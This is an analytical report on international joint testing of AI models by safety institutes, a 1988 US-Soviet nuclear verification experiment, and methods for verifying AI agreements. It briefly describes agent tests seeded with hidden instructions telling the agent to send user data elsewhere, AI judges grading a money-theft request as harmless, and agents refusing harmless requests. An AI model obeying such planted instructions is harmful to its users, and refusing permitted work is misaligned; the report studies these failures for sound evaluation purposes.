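The gap in mathematics came from a technical error. The three institutes exchanged their code and the records of the model's answers, read through them together, and traced the gap to two settings: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 percentage points, although the model had not changed.

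The American institute's reading comprehension score was 9.4 points higher than the British one because the two institutes instructed the model differently, not because anyone had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean institutes gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions. The American score therefore measured what the model could do with some help. Giving a model this kind of help is called elicitation, and a score means little unless the testers report how much of it they did.

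The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages and found it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave the model worked examples only in English, so native speakers at other institutes could have designed a fairer test.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants, but not the United States.

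The same nine participants then tested AI agents in a third exercise, whose first results came out in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate parts. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's data elsewhere, or a list of posts to publish, one of which included a password.

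The larger of the two models passed 46% of these tasks on average, and the smaller one 23%. In the earlier exercise, where models only answered questions, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The institutes used different models and tasks each time, so the comparison is rough. On some tasks, an agent could also fail without behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work the software. In English, agents made errors in carrying out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

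Two further AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and then people graded it too. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge's grades differed from the human graders' in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%. The AI judges were usually more lenient, and at least once they graded a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

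The British institute led the second part, on cyberattacks, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F in the report, on two public benchmarks, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. Each model had ten attempts at every task. The testers then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. In one set of runs, model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode but only about 11% on Cybench.

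Seah and colleagues also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. If one institute repaired such faults and another did not, they would report different abilities for the same model.

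Two institutes could report different scores for the same set of attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries, its average score is 20%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The average describes how reliable the model is, while the chance of at least one success is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying.

The two published accounts of the exercise contradict each other. According to Seah and colleagues, model E got worse as testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and model F hardly changed. In the British institute's shorter account, model F got worse and model E hardly changed. Someone probably swapped the labels, but the mistake would matter if a government were basing a decision on the results.

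### The network in 2026, without China

After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says that the change reflects the group's focus on measurement, and that Britain took over as coordinator.

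The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting and remains involved, but CAISI (2026) says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, on tests graded by software. Smaller groups also work together. For example, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the third exercise by jointly testing whether agents leak sensitive data in routine use, when nobody is trying to trick them.

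China is not a member. Mandarin Chinese was one of the languages in the third exercise, but no Chinese institute took part. Chinese testers can follow the guidance because it is public, but they miss the chance to compare code and logs with other institutes. The first exercise suggests that members learn the most from this comparison. The American and Chinese governments plan to exchange testing practices, which could give Chinese testers some of the same benefit without China joining.

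### What a joint test needs and what it gives away

If an American and a Chinese institute wanted to test the same model, they would first have to agree on what to measure. "Cyber ability", for instance, could mean finding a flaw in a program or planning a whole attack. Agreeing on definitions would reveal little, except perhaps which dangers each government takes most seriously.

Next, the institutes need shared tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using most of the tasks to adjust the test and reserving roughly 20 to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the reserved tasks while making adjustments. Keeping tasks private also helps, because a model that has seen them in training may score higher than its abilities warrant. Sharing them with a rival carries the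 same risks as exchanging exact test questions in government talks.

Then the two institutes have to agree on the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, how long it may work, and whether its safeguards are on. The network's guidance allows instructions to vary between models when testing what each can do, since wording that works well for one may work poorly for another. But sharing that wording reveals methods of drawing out a model's abilities, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as harder for rivals to cooperate on than shared protocols. The instructions the Americans used to raise a model's score on the reading test were harmless, but a method that raised a model's score on cyberattacks by as much would not be.

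Both sides have to score answers the same way, so they need to share a scoring guide. A guide for mathematics reveals nothing sensitive, but one for a question about making a pathogen would have to describe a correct answer.

The institutes also need access to the model. This is easy with an open-weight model, but testing a closed model puts either the test questions or the model at risk. If the tester sends questions to the developer's computers, the developer can record them, so a secret question may stay secret only until its first use. If the developer hands over the model, the tester can copy it. Allies can rely on a contract that bars the developer from keeping the questions, but a rival would have little reason to believe the developer would honor it.

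Finally, the institutes have to compare results. They could not have learned from the score alone why Singapore's mathematics result was too low. They needed the full logs, which contain the questions, the instructions and everything the model wrote. These logs make a result checkable, but they also reveal more than anything else the testers have. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a blog post in which Canada's institute favours openness about purpose and method but would withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as ways to defeat safeguards. This seems sensible, but it leaves outsiders least able to check the most important tests.

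### Five steps from shared forms to closed models

Rivals could accept this exposure in stages. They could start with forms of joint testing that reveal very little, and stop if the next step looks too risky.

| Step | What each side does | What it mainly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common reporting formats | Publishes its results under the same headings | Only what it chooses to report |
| 2. Reliability of test methods | Shares findings about what makes scores go wrong | Some of its general skill at testing |
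| 3. Harmless tasks on an open-weight model | Runs the same test and compares scores and logs | Mild elicitation methods |
| 4. Own models, shared protocol | Tests its own models and exchanges the results | Its models' strengths and weaknesses |
| 5. Each other's closed models | Lets the other side's testers question its models | Private tasks, weak safeguards and the models' answers |

A common format could be a simple form for recording the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Even allies have not fully agreed on one. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that the network's members and other participants in San Diego saw templates as useful but could not agree on how flexible they should be.

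For the second step, an American and a Chinese institute could each study how often AI judges disagree with people, or how many attempts a test needs. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts cost twice as much as five for little gain. Findings like this save testers money without making any model more dangerous.

The third step would copy the network's first exercise. Two institutes would download the same open-weight model and run the same mathematics or reading test. If their scores differed, they would exchange logs until they understood why. Success with school mathematics may not carry over to tests of dangerous abilities, which are more complicated and have answers that experts disagree about more. The exercise would still be useful practice, because institutes that can't agree on a mathematics score are unlikely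 to agree on whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

The fourth step is much harder because each side has to believe what the other reports. A government that wants its model to look harmless could give it plain instructions, as the British and Singaporean institutes did for the reading test, and honestly report the lower score. A shared protocol can specify how much effort testers should make, but that is difficult to define. The government could also test a weaker version than the one its laboratories use.

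Each side could check some of these reports by repeating the tests on released models. This would be easier for American testers, who can download many leading Chinese models and run them privately. Chinese testers cannot do that with closed American models, so China might object that a protocol with equal duties gives the United States more opportunity to check.

The fifth step carries nearly every risk. The visiting testers could find a way around the safeguards and not report it. They could also collect a large number of answers and use them to train their own models, which is close to what the United States already accuses China of doing. The host could limit the number of questions and watch what the testers ask, but it would then learn more about their tests. Neither government seems likely to agree to this soon.

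### Where biological and cyber tests belong

The risk of a joint test depends on the tasks as well as the model. Using an open-weight model reveals no secrets, but a joint test of whether it can help make a biological weapon would still expose both sides to dangerous questions and answers. Already public questions about ordinary laboratory work, like the ones the American institute used, could perhaps be part of the third step. Private tests of weapons knowledge are at least as sensitive as the fifth step, whatever model the testers use.

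Cyber tests vary more in how risky they are to share. The third exercise included cyberattacks, and the three institutes that ran them could share the tasks freely because both benchmarks were public. Rivals could do the same, although they might want to withhold their best elicitation methods. Sharing the 32 private British tasks would be riskier, because the institute wrote them partly to represent plausible misuse and a rival could learn from them which attacks Britain expects. Sharing the logs would be riskier still if they showed a working attack on software that people use.

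The United States and Britain can share more because they lose less when something leaks (a smaller L in the earlier formula for trust) and the chance of good faith is higher (a larger p). They have exchanged secret intelligence for decades, so they have cleared staff, rules for handling documents and some experience of whether the other keeps its word. If British testers learned a better way to bring out a model's cyber abilities, the United States would hardly expect them to use it against American power companies. Even so, the two governments ran separate tests in 2024, and Britain kept its biology findings out of the public reports.

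Rivals could try to avoid the problem by keeping their dangerous tests secret and telling each other only whether a model had passed an agreed level. They could first practise on harmless tasks until their scores matched. But two secret tests may not be equally hard. On the American cyber test, o1 scored ten points higher than the best comparison model, and on the British test it scored ten points lower. Allies who get such results can show each other the tasks and look for the reason, but an American and a Chinese institute with secret tests probably could not explain the disagreement.

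## How Cold War rivals tested verification together: the 1988 nuclear experiment

Rivals have run joint tests on nuclear weapons, which are more secret than AI models. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from the other side measured it. The official purpose was to test whether each country could measure the other's explosions well enough to check compliance with a treaty both had signed in 1974.

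### A limit that was hard to measure

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990. The official American reason for the delay was that the United States could not reliably tell whether Soviet tests stayed below the limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) disputes this.

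Nobody doubted that seismometers around the world would pick up an explosion of that size. The difficulty was working out its yield, the energy it released, from the shaking. Analysts measure the magnitude of the seismic waves and convert it with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The American values came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. Waves from the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lose much less strength, so the same bomb looks bigger there, and the bias correction has to allow for this. American scientists had seen how large the error could be in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

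The surest way to find the right correction is to learn the true yield of a few explosions at the site. The treaty's original protocol provided for exchanging this data, but only upon ratification, so the United States lacked it partly because it had not ratified the treaty.

In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel recommended a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a Soviet violation but made legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit look illegal. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, but all fall within the scatter expected from legal tests.

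Officials also described this scatter misleadingly. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have actually been 300. But a state planning a 300-kiloton test could not count on such a low reading, because it would have only about one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or less, and the same chance of one above 600.

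Combining independent measurements would have reduced the scatter. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor F is

F = e^(ln K / √Z).

With K = 2, using two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and using three reduces it to 1.5. Seismologists had three suitable kinds of wave but needed stations inside the Soviet Union to make full use of them.

President Ronald Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But for a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable could change the result by about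 50 kilotons.

Experts disagreed about whether this was necessary. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, held that remote seismology was not accurate enough for effective verification. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. The two claims are compatible, because seismology was weak until someone calibrated it for the Soviet sites, which required Soviet help.

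### Two explosions, two methods

In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva to work on the problem. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time scientists from the American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories had been able to work together. The two governments signed an agreement on the experiment in Moscow in May 1988. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side recorded both explosions with its own on-site equipment, and distant seismic stations recorded them too.

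The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and it may well have been right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 is consistent with a true yield from about 125 to 212 kilotons. But by the same reasoning, the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations may also have complied.

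Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic measurement and estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, well below the limit.

Both sides restricted what the visitors could learn. CORRTEX measures how the rock moves, which reveals the size of the explosion but little about the bomb. The White House called the method nonintrusive in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). But a cable that close to a bomb can also pick up the electrical pulse from the detonation, which might give away something about the design. The rules the two governments later adopted let the host block the signal at the moment of the pulse. Visitors also had to bring two identical sets of equipment, so the host could choose one for the measurement and examine the other for hidden sensors.

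The governments also kept data from the public. By 1993 the United States still had not released the official yield of the Soviet explosion, or the yields Moscow had supplied for five earlier Soviet tests to help with calibration. Van der Vink and Paine cite a sworn statement that the Soviet side was willing to publish them. The National Archives hold a list of the Energy Department's records of the experiment, some of them classified. Outside scientists therefore had less data to work with. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests, four of which had been recorded by a seismic station in Norway. All four measurements fell within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. These results support the case for calibrated seismology, although the sample is small.

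### What the experiment changed, and what the thaw changed

The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the explosion on site and use seismic stations in the testing country. It could also inspect the rock at the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September.

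This changed little in practice, because both countries had observed the limit since 1976. The Soviet Union also conducted its last nuclear test a month after the Senate vote, so American inspectors had almost no chance to use the new procedures there.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the experiment with developing the confidence-building steps that made ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, said the two sides came to trust each other by working step by step. These recollections are probably sincere, but they come from scientists who valued the collaboration, and they provide little evidence of what their governments would have done without it.

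The same account also describes the experiment as a product of the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The order of events supports this, since the Soviet Union had agreed to admit foreign observers before the experiment. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which included inspections on each other's territory.

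Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that verification was never the main obstacle. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing weapons and used the technical dispute to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it needs a cable placed beside an explosion announced in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Defense Department post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as advantages.

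Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and van der Vink for a consortium of seismologists, so both had a professional interest in the dispute. But part of their evidence is hard to dismiss. In 1987 the White House complained that seismologists had no data from the Soviet Union while rejecting a proposal, which Moscow seemed ready to accept, to put 12 American seismic stations there.

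Political scientists also tend to put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of a 2026 book by Jane Vaynman, says that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise seems to fit that pattern.

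Still, the thaw did not settle where to drill the hole or how to keep the people measuring the explosion from learning the bomb's design. Some senators had also doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests with confidence, and the Senate had twice failed to complete ratification. The experiment probably did more to shape the agreement and get it through the Senate than to make the two governments want one.

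### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, restate the earlier objection to inspections as two requirements. Inspections must reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating. They must not reveal so much about other things, such as how well a base is defended, that the inspectors' government might do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

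Their model makes the first requirement precise. A state has no reason to arm in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint benefit of the agreement, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw after cheating. W − V is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after getting caught, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future slightly.

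If we ignore the discount and use invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 50 for W − V and 1 for k, the right side equals 4 and the left side equals 1 + 9τ. Monitoring must then catch at least one attempt in three. The two states could make a deal if inspectors could catch half of all attempts before learning a dangerous amount, but not if they could catch only a fifth, even though both states would gain from a deal.

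The model also implies that lack of trust alone does not prevent arms control. If inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, rivals could always find a workable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, by adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Inspections must be more intrusive for small weapons that a state can build quickly, at many sites, or in factories that look civilian. They are also more dangerous if other secrets are nearby. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

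Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After 1991 the United States wanted to be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, and he had stopped his programmes by 1996. But the office that hid those programmes also protected him personally. American intelligence officers had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States supported attempts to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

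In the INF negotiations, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman may overstate their case when they say that domestic politics gets in the way of arms control only because the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy is usually severe. The White House turned down the 12 seismic stations, which would have improved monitoring with little apparent risk to American secrets. If Coe and Vaynman were right, American opponents of test limits should have welcomed the stations. Some officials did not want the next agreement, and they could cite the trade-off as a respectable reason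 to oppose it.

### How the experiment narrowed the gap

The experiment and the accompanying data exchange eased both requirements. Knowing the yields of a few Soviet explosions made every distant seismometer more useful. Because the formula is logarithmic, the bias multiplies every estimate from a site by roughly the same factor. If analysts estimate a 100-kiloton explosion at 250 kilotons, they can divide later estimates from that site by 2.5. This improves monitoring from outside the country without requiring more inspectors.

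The experiment also gave both sides practical evidence of what a visit would expose. Before 1988, Soviet generals could only guess what Americans might learn from a cable near a Soviet bomb. Afterwards, Soviet scientists had handled the equipment, used a similar system in Nevada and watched the Americans work. In the model's terms, the governments could now accept more inspection before it became dangerous.

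Joint verification was easier because the treaty limits a single number, the explosive yield of a test. A well-designed instrument can measure the yield while revealing almost nothing else. A treaty on warhead design would have needed far more intrusive checks.

### Locks and cameras

Rivals have found at least two other ways to share something useful without exposing too much. One is to share an idea and let the other side build the device. In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. Soviet engineers could design their own versions, so neither side had to show the other a weapon. The United States also didn't need proof that the Soviets used the locks, because it lost nothing if they ignored the idea.

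Jeffrey Ding's research suggests that this works less well for more complex devices. The United States considered helping China with such locks in the 1990s but decided against it, partly because it feared revealing too much about its own weapons.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 restricted the sensors that member states could use on observation flights over each other's territory. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union had rejected them as spying. The treaty addressed this objection by limiting ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank closely. Member states certified each aircraft and its sensors, officials from the observed country flew on board, and any member could buy copies of the pictures.

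The camera could not record the finest details, so the observed state did not have to trust the observers to look away from its secrets. But good technical design did not protect the treaty from bad relations. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* includes it among the abandoned agreements.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

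Governments could test ways of measuring AI development before agreeing on any limit, much as the superpowers tested CORRTEX before ratifying the treaty. One side might train a small, harmless model with a known amount of computing power, and the other might try to estimate that amount with its own tool. They could then swap roles. The two identical sets of equipment would also help against sabotage, because the host might choose to examine the set in which the visitor had hidden something.

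The nuclear case also suggests agreeing in advance on how to treat borderline results. Under any limit on training compute, some readings would fall slightly above the limit, and a suspicious government could call each one a violation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, but this did not prevent a decade of accusations. A margin of error that both sides worked out through joint tests might prevent more of these disputes.

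A numerical limit can also become less effective. Both superpowers could test larger bombs for almost two years before the 150-kiloton limit took effect, and the United States used the time to test designs for its next generation of warheads. Later, more accurate missiles made very large warheads less important. An AI limit with a distant starting date could cause a similar rush, and better training methods could make a fixed amount of computing power more dangerous every year.

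### Where it fails

Large nuclear explosions are rare and can be detected worldwide. Between 1976 and 1990 the two countries carried out about 500 underground tests, roughly 36 a year. Data centres, by contrast, run day and night, and a dangerous training run produces no distinctive signal. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, but the images do not show what the chips are computing.

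Computation also has many commercial uses, whereas a 200-kiloton explosion had almost none. Companies use the same chips to train chatbots, design medicines and, potentially, build cyberweapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that cooperation on military technology depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. AI looks difficult on both counts.

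An AI inspector could also steal secrets more easily than the Soviet scientists in Nevada could, because someone with enough access to a data centre could copy a model worth billions of dollars. Much of that information belongs to private companies, which may fear a commercial rival as much as a foreign government. The weapons laboratories of 1988 worked for the state and did not have this commercial concern. Proposed devices for monitoring AI chips would have to reveal how much computing took place while hiding nearly everything else about it.

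The nuclear inspectors could also rely on seismometers abroad. CORRTEX worked only for announced explosions, but the seismometers would have recorded a 300-kiloton bomb that the Soviet Union secretly set off somewhere else. A joint AI experiment could show that a tool correctly measures a training run in a declared data centre, but it would not reveal whether the same government had an undeclared one.

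## Checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training and use

Correctly measuring one declared training run would not be enough to check compliance with an AI agreement. The developer might have trained a different model from the one it described, or might be training a second one in a building that no inspector has visited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines what a complete set of checks would need. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and was released as a working paper without formal peer review.

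The rules cover only large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. This leaves out small projects, some of which could be dangerous, but it spares governments from monitoring ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check and enforce AI agreements, similarly excludes consumer graphics cards.

### Four claims to check

Companies would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The inspecting side could be a rival government or an international body. Baker and colleagues split its task into four claims:

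- The declared work happened as described. If a company says that certain data and code produced a model, they really did.
- The declared models, data and code have the required properties. For instance, the model passes an agreed safety test.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of undeclared chips spread over many small sites.

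If all four claims are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. But a government that wants to cheat needs only one weak check. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims and a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The government would build the hidden data centre, and raising the other chances to 99% would barely deter it.

The second claim also depends on the rule being good. Inspectors could prove that a model had passed a safety test, but the model could still be dangerous if the test was poor.

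Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence for these claims, which they call layers.

| Layer | What inspectors use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Data that chips or servers exchange | Early prototypes |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and similar readings, plus reruns of sample work | Simple meters exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
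| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Several layers of checks would be harder to fool than one. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). In practice the layers would probably not be fully independent, since a government that controls a data centre's staff can influence both the equipment and what people say about it.

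### Records kept by the chips

Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Under an AI agreement, that software could make a chip sign a record of every job, including which code and data produced which model. This would give inspectors the most direct view of the work, because with the other layers they have to infer it from outside.

A second feature, Confidential Computing, could protect secrets during an inspection. The developer supplies an encrypted model, and the inspectors supply an encrypted test. Each side reads the program that will combine them. The chip then runs the program in a protected area, and the inspectors receive only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

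The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated part of this approach in a trial. Lawfare concludes from the trial that verification without revealing secrets is already possible for AI. It also argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors because programmers can design it to retain nothing beyond what the task requires.

Baker and colleagues are less confident, because the secrecy depends on the chip's security features. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. The partners in the British trial wanted it to succeed, but a state trying to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and might also have influence over the company that designed them.

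Many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so chip-based checks seem more realistic for a future generation of hardware than for existing data centres.

### Taps and reruns

Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. Their makers can design them for security alone, and both sides can examine them. One such device, a network tap, copies the data that passes between servers, or between a data centre and the outside world. The blogger nacicankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centres at several levels of the network.

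Inspectors can check the data without taking it from the company, which stores it. A network tap can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the content. Inspectors can later request a random piece of the data, check it against the hash, and rerun the declared job to see whether it produces the same traffic.

The rerun needs computers that both sides trust, so Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters". The inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, while the inspected side controls the room around them and limits how much information leaves it. The inspectors can then rely on the result, and the company can be fairly sure that its model won't leak.

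Rerunning a small random sample of segments from a training record can be a powerful check. If 10% of the segments were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false segment about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Inspectors would still have to recognise it. Baker and colleagues warn that a rerun alone may not expose every false record, so inspectors would also need to test the data and code.

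Honestly reported work may also not match exactly when someone repeats it. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change a model's output slightly. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles to repeating a finished model's work and think engineers can remove all of them, for example by fixing the random settings and using whole-number arithmetic.

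Taps would be most informative between individual chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the connecting hardware to put them there. Encrypted traffic is also of little use to inspectors unless the company shares the key, which could make the data easier to steal.

### Staff and spies

A large AI project is hard to hide from the people working on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for the first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

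The more people know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then about 63% with 100 people and about 18% with 20. A cheating government would therefore keep the group small and choose loyal people. It may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more engineering work.

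A whistleblower programme has to protect its sources from an employer, and perhaps a government, that watches their phones and computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a nearby office guarded by the inspecting side. All visits would last the same time, so employees who made a report would not stand out. During the visit, employees could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about their own work and say whether they were accurate. They might notice a false declaration even if they had not known about any violation.

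Rewards for whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and gives successful informants 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. An AI programme would have to confirm allegations independently before paying, because rewards also encourage false ones.

Interviews could take place in the same office. Inspectors would ask an agreed, narrow set of questions and compare the answers. Several people telling the same lie may contradict each other about details, though well-prepared liars may not. More reliable lie detectors would strengthen interviews, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

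Baker and colleagues consider these programmes almost ready because they need little new technology. They look much harder politically, since the US and Chinese governments would both have to let engineers who know valuable secrets talk privately to a rival's representatives.

National intelligence agencies do not need such permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. But a government may not want to reveal how it obtained its evidence, and other countries may then refuse to believe that evidence.

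Staff and spies could also help protect the devices. A state would need engineers to tamper with a tap or a chip, and any of them could report it.

### Finding hidden chips

Most of the technical devices are useless in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of searching mainly for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is fairly easy to monitor. A search for a few huge buildings might also miss a large project, because separate data centres can increasingly work together on one model.

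Inspectors would record each chip at the factory, then check random samples of chips until they are retired. In declared data centres, they could count chips and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately if they gave inspectors access. A more advanced method would estimate a chip's rough location from how quickly it responds to servers in known places, but this requires better protection for the secret key that identifies the chip.

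Chips that companies have already bought leave a serious gap in this plan. Inspectors would have to trace them through sales records and visits, and would probably not find them all. Baker and colleagues would supplement the search with satellite images, financial audits and records from suppliers of specialised equipment. They also suggest checking a building's design during construction, as the IAEA does, to rule out hidden rooms. They consider none of these methods sufficient by itself.

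Unlike Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart organise the problem around three goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and making sure that a safety test examines the right model. Their main conclusion is that physical access can often replace missing technology. This makes an early agreement more plausible, but more access also exposes more secrets, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found so damaging to arms control.

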